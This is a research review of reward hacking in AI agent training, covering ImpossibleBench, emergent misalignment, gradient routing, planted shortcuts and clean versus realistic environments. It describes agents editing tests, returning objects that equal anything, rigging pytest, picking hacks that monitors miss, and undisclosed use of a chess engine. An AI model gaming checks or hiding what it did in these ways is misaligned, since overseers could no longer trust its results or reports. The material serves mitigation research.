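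Across all three tasks, language-model judges that saw both scores classified 57.1 percent of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88 percent of their runs that both judges classified as hacking, either by naming the shortcut or by questioning their own method.

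The figure for agents that received no warning is harder to interpret. They were told to maximise the public score, and averaging a customer's past behaviour is good practice if the program will serve the same customers. The 54 percent is better evidence of cheating, because those agents had been told that such methods were not allowed.

### Tests that contradict the task

A designer can also make honest success impossible, so that any success must be a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by altering the tests of existing programming tasks. One method changed a single expected result, for example from the correct 2 to an incorrect 3. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same call had to return two different results. Agents could see and edit the tests, but their instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests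 alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong.

GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong result, and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks in which one test expected a wrong result. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any text, or making two objects count as different at first and as equal after the tests had compared their order.

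When a test and a description disagree, a programmer could arguably trust the test, but using an object that equals everything is hard to defend as an honest reading of the task. Cheating also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions and 1 percent with the strictest ones. The strict instructions worked less well for OpenAI's o3, whose cheating rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

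Agents also seem to cheat sometimes because they have no other way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking a person for help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks.

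In 2026, Roth and colleagues ran the same kind of test on four of the five models in their study, all except Gemini. The models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks. Because the rates depend so strongly on the prompt, they don't show on their own that newer models cheat more. The models' ranking is more informative, since GLM-5.2 opened the planted folder most often of the four but cheated least on the impossible tasks. On a third test, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated more than 2 percent of the time.

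### Two checkers for one program

Impossible tasks can't show whether an agent would have solved the problem honestly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary programming tasks with two checkers. The lenient one, which rewards the agent during training, runs the agent's program with the testing tool pytest in a folder where the agent can add files. The strict one, used only to audit the results, loads the program separately, calls the required function on the same inputs and compares the outputs as text, without starting pytest.

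| What the agent submits | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program | Pass | Pass |
| A program that ends the tests early and signals success | Pass | Fail |
| An object that counts as equal to anything | Pass | Fail |
| A settings file that makes pytest report failures as passes | Pass | Fail |
| A correct program that the strict checker can't handle | Pass | Fail |
| A stored list of the expected outputs | Pass | Pass |

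A program that passes only the lenient checker may therefore still be an honest attempt. Hu and colleagues count it as a hack only if a detector also finds one of the three known tricks in the code. The detector alone would not be enough, since a program can contain a trick that never runs or that wasn't needed to pass.

In one experiment, four small models trained for 500 steps. When the prompt described the tricks, the lenient pass rate rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. Hacking also emerged when the models had read about the testing tools in earlier training and the prompt did not mention the tricks.

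Programs written by the trained agents could lead other models to hack. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten example programs from a hacking agent, all of which had passed the lenient checker. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 84.9 percent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. None of these models had trained in the leaky environment, so a shortcut that designers keep for an experiment can affect other agents if programs that exploit it leave the experiment.

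A designer with a strict checker would normally use it for the reward. Keeping the lenient one makes sense for research, or when the strict checker takes too much compute to run on every rollout. Comparing the two checkers also cannot reveal a shortcut that both accept. The two Qwen models in the study learned to store expected outputs, which passed both checkers because they used the same inputs. Giving the strict checker new inputs would expose this shortcut, but not every other one.

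### What else a model learns from rewarded shortcuts

A model that learns to hack its training environment may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models in coding environments with known weaknesses. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models learned to exploit these weaknesses and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, feigned agreement with their training and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

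The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked, but it did not develop the broader misbehaviour. The idea is that a model rewarded for hacking against its developers' wishes also learns to defy them more generally. If the prompt permits hacking, the model is only following instructions when it hacks.

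Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 altered programming tasks like those in *ImpossibleBench*. The prompt included hints about the available hacks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly every rollout. Jose and Stastny then scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

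Models that learned to hack without permission became clearly more misaligned. Those whose prompt stated that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" still hacked, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to hack. Patching the environment's weaknesses also kept misalignment low, and it prevented the hacking as well. Because the altered tasks couldn't be solved honestly, the experiment can't measure how well an agent learns the intended skill when it has permission to hack.

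Permission also seems to work only if it is present during training. Jose and Stastny tried to instil it beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model accepted this view and defended it in debates, but after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated view of hacking is therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack will affect it.

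Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's results have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models consistently learned to hack, but became severely misaligned only on some tests. When training penalized them for drifting too far from the starting model, they hacked while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which permission to hack made no measurable difference. EleutherAI, which built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. Hacking does lead to wider misalignment in some models, but designers can't yet predict which ones or count on permission to prevent it.

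### Character training against a reward for hacking

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model can be given principles firm enough to resist a faulty reward. They first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. This character training used documents about the rules, example answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. They then trained the model in coding environments that rewarded hacking.

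The original gpt-oss-20b, without character training, went from hacking 3 percent of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks to 38 percent. The character-trained versions also learned to hack. Khursheed and colleagues then tried to reinforce the character training by devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about gaming a metric. This did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks.

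Character training had some lasting effect on tasks unlike those in the coding environments, such as writing a thank-you note when the prompt reveals that the grader counts words like "grateful". On such tasks, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model, even after both had learned to hack code.

A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60 percent in the same number of steps and roughly matched the original model after 120. They had retained their rules, but 92 percent of their harmful answers included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". Such reasoning appeared in 34 percent of the original model's harmful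 answers.

A monitor could look for such arguments, but on impossible SWE-bench coding tasks, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The character-trained models seem to have hacked on tasks where hacks are harder to spot.

The test was severe because every coding environment was hackable, and it used one fairly small model. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that practising the rules in longer coding tasks might work better than answering single questions about them. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a reason to expect the questions to fail. If an agent can tell alignment training from training on tasks, it can learn to respect the rules only when it is in alignment training.

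### Teaching restraint with planted shortcuts

Planted shortcuts would let designers train agents not to take shortcuts in the environments where they are likely to do so. They also make penalties more dependable, because their use is easier to detect. According to Baum, training can favour breaking a rule whenever this scores higher on average than obeying it, even after penalties. Suppose success earns 1 point, a shortcut succeeds 90 percent of the time, the honest route succeeds 2 percent of the time, and each detected use of the shortcut loses 1 point. If the detector catches a share p of uses, the shortcut scores 0.9 − p on average and the honest route scores 0.02, so the honest route scores higher only if p is above 0.88. Few detectors are that reliable on real shortcuts, but a file watcher catches every use of a planted file.

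Roth and colleagues propose using planted shortcuts in training but leave it for future work. The risk is that an agent would learn to avoid the planted files rather than shortcuts in general, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. It would then still use an accidental leak that no watcher covers. Varying the name, place and type of the planted shortcuts should make this less likely. To measure how well the agent avoids other types of shortcut, designers could keep some types out of training and test the agent on those. They would need to test more than one type, because behaviour on one poorly predicts behaviour on another.

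A penalty also leaves the honest route as hard as before, so the agent may learn to leave the planted file alone and fail.

### Gradient routing: learning the shortcut in a removable part

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let the agent learn the shortcut but try to store what it learns where they can delete it. Training normally adjusts numbers throughout a neural network, so a bad habit becomes mixed up with useful skills. Ward and colleagues keep the original network fixed and add two small groups of neurons to each of its layers, one called "retain" and the other "forget". Training then works as follows:

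1. The agent makes its rollouts with both groups switched on and receives the ordinary reward, including for hacks.
2. A monitor flags the rollouts in which it detects a hack.
3. Flagged rollouts change only the forget group, at double strength. All other rollouts change both groups.
4. The agent also practises in a second environment without known shortcuts. There, only the retain group is switched on, and only that group changes.
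5. After training, the researchers delete the forget group.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Three use a shortcut that the monitor flags, one succeeds honestly and four fail. In ordinary GRPO the average reward is 0.5, so training reinforces all four successes by +0.5 each. Ward and colleagues leave the flagged attempts out of the average, which drops to 0.2. In both groups, the honest success now gets +0.8 and each failure gets −0.2. The shortcuts also get +0.8, but only in the forget group, so the retain group learns as if the agent had made only the other five attempts.

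Detection never changes the reward, as in Lu and colleagues' repairs during training, so the agent gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor can't detect.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle in which the agent has to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The agent returns its solution with a copy of the test, and it gets the reward if the solution passes that copy. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detects only the first of these cheats.

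When the researchers penalized flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule in about 26 percent of rollouts, which the monitor would not have detected. Permitting hacking in the prompt reduced hacking after the researchers removed the prompt, but did not eliminate it. With gradient routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of rollouts while the forget group was switched on, but it hardly hacked after the researchers deleted that group. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzle with no shortcuts was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training, about as good as the best alternatives.

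The method's success depended on the routing. When Ward and colleagues trained both groups on every rollout and then deleted the forget group, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time. They also tried a version of the method on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which they trained to imitate recorded coding sessions, including some that contained hacks. This model never hacked, even when the prompt encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings.

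The method still needs a clean environment for the practice in step 4, but that environment can use a different task. For the arithmetic puzzle, Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems. Practising on those alone improved the model's arithmetic only slightly, so most of the gain came from the environment with shortcuts.

Unfamiliar shortcuts remain a problem. If the monitor misses a hack, that rollout also trains the retain group, and deleting the forget group may not remove the habit. In the puzzle, the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, so they hardly tested the method. Ward and colleagues also trained a very small model in six toy environments, where flagging some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the others, but they had added a penalty for flagged hacks to the practice environment. What the forget group had learned sometimes carried over to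 other kinds of hacking in other environments, so it may be more general than a single trick.

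## Clean or realistic: what the cases show about the trade-off

Gradient routing uses two training environments, one with shortcuts and one without. Most designers have only one environment, so they must decide whether to remove each shortcut. The table lists ten cases and the result of each decision.

| Case | Easy route | Designers' change | What agents then learned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
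| Minecraft, Diamond environment | Opening chests, trading | Left out the "use" button | To obtain a diamond, in 0.4% of rollouts | No eating, beds, doors or menus |
| Minecraft, false crafting | Getting items without materials | Trained the agent first on videos of early play | To make an iron pickaxe, in over 80% of rollouts | None, but the fault remained |
| Hide-and-seek | Running away for ever | Added walls and a penalty | To build shelters, and later to surf on boxes | None reported |
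| StarCraft II | Letting the built-in player fight | Changed the boundary and the units' automatic responses | To win battles, some by timing alone | Less like the full game |
| NetHack | Hallucinating the Oracle | Stopped counting successes during hallucination | To find the real Oracle, but less often | None reported |
| Atari | Replaying memorised button presses | Made actions sometimes repeat | To play almost as well as before (DQN) | Lower scores, and far less exploration for one method |
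| CoinRun | Running right | Moved the coin in 2% of levels | To run past the coin much less often | None reported |
| Walking robot | Sliding along on the hips | Ended rollouts when the torso dropped | To walk upright | A way of moving without feet |
| Bug repair | Reading the published fix | Disabled Git | To solve 56.4% of test tasks, up from 41.8% | No practice with version history |
| 256 Python repositories | Editing tests, reading exposed answers | Repaired environments during training | To solve 46.7% of new tasks in eight attempts, against 21.7% without repairs | None reported |

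Half the rows show no downside, but mostly because nobody measured one. Researchers usually check whether agents still use the shortcut, but seldom check which useful abilities were lost when it was removed. Among the coding studies, *SWE-Master* came closest to checking this. It restored a trained agent's access to Git and found that the agent did slightly worse.

### When the easy route is part of the skill

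Looting and trading are ordinary ways to play Minecraft, so an environment without them tests something narrower than playing the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) at Google DeepMind instead let four agents use any means within the rules of survival mode to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents set up their first base in a village, where they found lava for a portal they needed. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

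Some of those deaths were deliberate. A player who dies returns to their bed, so the agents jumped into the void to get home from the dragon's island, as human players also do. In the Diamond environment, dying ends the rollout, so an agent could never learn to do this.

Another of their methods, reading the dragon's internal state, is harder to classify. The agents did this through the software library they used to control their characters, and could see the number of the dragon's current behaviour phase. A person at the screen would have to judge the phase from how the dragon moves. The agents' instructions told them not to exploit flaws in the environment, and a fifth agent that watched for such exploits reported none. Reading the dragon's state is fair if the intended skill is planning and teamwork, but it would be a shortcut in a test of playing from what a human sees.

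Designers can also remove only some of the easy items. Fu and colleagues switched off Minecraft's bonus chest, a chest of free supplies near the starting point, but left villages on. Their agent couldn't count on free tools, though it might still find some.

In software repositories, researchers commonly allow agents to use earlier commits but not later ones. Ludwig and colleagues also consider the agent's intent, letting it list the repository's branches unless its reasoning shows that it is looking for the answer.

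*CheatBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to 20 repair tasks that keep their Git history and access to GitHub. The agent may read documentation and ordinary history. Deliberately searching for the existing solution counts as cheating even if the search fails, but finding it by accident counts only if the agent uses it. This leaves the agent with an engineer's normal tools, but a person or another model must judge the purpose of each search. Removing the solution from the environment would make that judgment unnecessary.

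One way to decide such cases is to ask whether the route would exist in real work. When a user reports a new bug, the project has its old commits but not the future fix, so learning to read old commits carries over to real work and learning to find the future fix does not. The answer changes if the job is to maintain an old version of a program, because a newer version may already contain the fix, and copying it is then the right thing to do. This test is less useful for Minecraft, where village chests exist in ordinary play but a designer who wants to teach crafting still has good reason to block access to them.

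Closing every unexpected route would also prevent some discoveries. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote to design experiments with entangled light particles. Krenn had worked out that the available parts allowed at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, a measure of how complex the link between the particles can be. The program found a design with ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn realised that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, which nobody had applied to this problem. If Krenn had written the limit of nine into the program as a rule, it would have ruled out this design. A person has to examine what the search finds, because the search can't distinguish an insight from a loophole.

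### Removing a chess engine or defining the rule

Designers can leave a shortcut open and tell the agent not to use it, but the agent may interpret that rule differently than they do, as a chess experiment from November 2026 suggests.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test by Dean Valentine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play one game against a strong chess program. Its instructions described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The machine had a chess engine, and the instructions didn't prohibit using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final report.

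Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, and so linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition: the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention the engine. Astra read it at the start of each of the five new attempts, never used the engine, and lost every game.

Hoang then looked for the shortest wording that worked, trying 41 versions three times each and the best five another ten times. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", the agent used the engine in one game out of ten. It never used the engine with three one-line definitions based on reasoning, but did in three games out of ten with "Your own knowledge".

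The samples are small. The drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to be chance, but five clean attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 45 percent, and ten with a rate of up to about 26 percent. The difference between three uses and none in ten games could easily be luck. Hoang also tested only one model on one task.

The experiment weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule in the original version. It doesn't make the original behaviour harmless, because Astra also failed to disclose the engine. In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a user can't try dozens of wordings and keep the one that works. To use an AI system safely, people need to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

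Deleting the engine would have prevented Astra from using it, however the instructions were worded, but would have shown nothing about how Astra interprets them. Agents can break a stated rule, and sometimes do. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, telling models to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and models generally hacked more on harder tasks. An unenforced rule is even weaker during training, because breaking it still earns the agent reward.

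### The case for clean environments

An agent in a clean environment has to improve at the task to earn more reward, but an agent with a shortcut available can earn more while learning less. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) shows this by comparing models trained with a loophole to models trained without one. Training continued until the models with the loophole earned more reward. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the loophole was a hint in the prompt of each mathematics problem. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) used a similar design and also found that the model learned to exploit the loophole, which harmed its ability to reason.

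Clean environments also make scores easier to compare. If one agent works out a repair and another copies it, they can get the same score without having the same skill. Poolside's model, whose score jumped on a single benchmark, is an example. Leaks probably distort comparisons most on long tasks. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models seldom hacked tasks of one or two steps, but the rate rose sharply at five steps.

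But nobody can be sure an environment is clean. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training and still had to make repairs in 114 environment repositories during the run. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated models looking for loopholes in rules on matters such as drug patents and credit cards, with new rules added to close the loopholes they found. After 100 rounds, the models were still finding more. Many of the new rules blocked only the wording of an exploit, so the models reworded it and kept using the same mechanism.

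That result may be due more to poor patches than to patching in general. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* itself makes an exception for patches that repair the reward. But even a careful designer can close only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and there are far more shortcuts in the physical world.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, to run at 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, a part that stores and releases charge. Large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so Layzell left them out and had a computer search for a design using ten transistors.

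The computer used an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. It generated many circuits, scored each one, and combined and altered the better ones to make the next generation. A board of electronic switches connected the transistors in each new arrangement, so the computer tested real circuits rather than simulated ones.

For signals above 60 cycles per second, the score was

amplitude + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − distance from target)

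where k is a constant and the frequencies come from 20 measurements over two thousandths of a second. The second part rewards a steady signal close to the target. The first part rewards any output at all, including noise. Layzell added it because transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so early circuits would otherwise have had nothing to improve on.

Some circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers. Metal tracks on the circuit board worked as an aerial, and the transistors amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves were steady enough during the brief measurement for the circuits to score well.

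Leaving out the capacitors removed the usual way to produce a steady signal, but the search could still use anything else in the room that affected the circuit. Other circuits from the same line of work depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. One group worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron.

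The experiment also succeeded, though retellings tend to leave this out. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency, without capacitors. However, replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, so these circuits also relied on accidental properties of their particular hardware.

A metal enclosure might have kept the radio waves out, and a longer measurement might have exposed the unsteady signals, but neither would have dealt with the soldering iron. Bird and Layzell note that tighter constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would also rule out unconventional designs, including new kinds of sensor. The radio was useless as an oscillator, but they valued it because the search had built a sensor that nobody had specified.

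### The case for realistic environments

An agent that will work with version history, web search and other people's code needs practice with them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests that whether agents learn a skill depends on how often training calls for it. Its agents played a simple game in which a familiar tool, such as a key, usually worked, but switching to another tool was sometimes better. When switching was the better choice often enough in training, reinforcement learning taught the agents to switch at the right times. On new problems, the trained agents closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy.

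When agents rarely needed to switch tools, training strengthened their preference for the usual tool and left them worse off than before. A coding agent trained without version history or the web might similarly learn to keep using the tools it has, even when an engineer would look something up. Nobody has tested this directly, and software work is very different from a small game.

The other argument is that an agent in a clean environment never finds a shortcut that works, so it can't practise leaving one alone. It may behave well there only because it has no opportunity to misbehave.

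But a realistic environment can just as easily teach the agent to take the shortcut, because any route that succeeds earns the reward. Training an agent to decline shortcuts therefore depends on detecting when it takes them. In toy environments, Ward and colleagues tried penalising the hacks their monitor flagged and, separately, discarding them. Both methods nearly eliminated the hacks the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it couldn't, because the agents had learned which shortcuts would go undetected. Planted shortcuts avoid this problem, since software can log every use, but an agent may learn to avoid only the planted ones.

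### What a clean test cannot count

Suppose 30 percent of an agent's real tasks contain a shortcut, and the agent takes it half the time. Then 15 percent of its results (0.30 × 0.50) are illegitimate. A clean test contains no shortcuts, so it cannot detect this, however many tasks it includes.

The shortcut also inflates the success rate. Suppose the agent solves 40 percent of tasks without the shortcut, and the shortcut always works. If it takes the shortcut in 150 of 1,000 real tasks and solves 340 of the other 850, then 490 results pass, nearly a third of them through the shortcut. A clean test would correctly measure the agent's skill at 40 percent, while a realistic test that counted only passes would give 49 percent.

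A designer therefore needs the clean test to measure skill and a realistic test that records shortcut use to measure conduct. In the realistic test, estimating the 50 percent figure to within ten percentage points requires about 100 tasks that contain a shortcut, which means about 330 real tasks in total if only 30 percent of them contain one.

The 15 percent can fall if there are fewer shortcuts or if the agent takes them less often. After release, designers usually control only the agent, because the shortcuts are in other people's repositories and on their machines. Agents also tend to cheat more on hard tasks, so a rate measured on easy tasks would be too low for hard ones.

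### Combining the two

Some direct evidence supports training in clean environments and testing in realistic ones. Lu and colleagues' agents almost never hacked new tasks with open shortcuts if repairs to their training environments had begun at the start of training. Jose and Stastny found that training in a patched environment also kept wider misbehaviour low.

Lu and colleagues' model never hacked the new tasks before this training either. So the result shows that clean training can prevent a hacking habit from forming, but not that it teaches an agent to resist shortcuts it would otherwise take. The model was also small, and it answered each task in a single turn, which gave it less opportunity to go looking for an answer than an agent that works for hours.

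Evidence on mixing clean and leaky tasks is more varied. In two other runs, which can be compared, Lu and colleagues repaired the environments only once, before training. When 247 of the 256 environments were still exploitable, the agent later hacked most new tasks. When 64 were, it hardly hacked at all. So a quarter of the environments may be faulty without causing much hacking, at least in this setting. The researchers ran each method once, and nobody has tried the proportions in between.

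The proportion of exceptions needed elsewhere depends on how much the agent loses when the shortcut fails. Exceptions in 2 percent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, where an agent that ran past the coin lost the reward. In Yang and colleagues' study, needless searches usually carried no penalty, and the misleading cue lost most of its effect only when more than about 20 percent of its appearances were exceptions. When Khursheed and colleagues mixed in lessons about good conduct instead of clean tasks, their models kept hacking the coding tasks.

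Moving from leaky environments to clean ones has worked poorly once an agent has learned to exploit shortcuts. When Lu and colleagues began repairs late, the agent kept hacking new tasks. Repaired environments stop rewarding shortcuts, but they do little to train the agent out of using them where they still work.

Go-Explore successfully used a similar approach on Atari, first searching without randomness and then training with it. The difference is that the second phase trained a new neural network on the solutions the search had found, and the network earned reward only for those it could reproduce under random conditions.

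Developers can also permit the shortcut during training and withdraw permission later. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers told two small models about a loophole in an arithmetic task, and both came to exploit it in nearly every rollout. When the researchers removed the mention of the loophole from the prompt, the hacking almost disappeared. Ward and colleagues tried a similar method on a similar puzzle, but some hacking remained. An agent that hacks in nearly every rollout also gets almost no practice at the intended skill, so permission may contain the habit without teaching the agent much.

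No one has properly tested the opposite order, with clean environments first and realistic ones later. Deng and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen training recipe might delay hacking while preserving learning, but their experiments predict when hacking takes over, not how much skill the agent gains before then.

One reason to try clean training first is that penalties work better on an agent that already has the skill. In the earlier example of a penalised shortcut that works 90 percent of the time, the agent succeeded honestly in only 2 percent of attempts, so the detector had to catch more than 88 percent of uses. If clean training first raises honest success to 60 percent, catching just over 30 percent is enough. On the hardest tasks, the agent would still seldom succeed honestly, so the detector would have to be almost as good as before.
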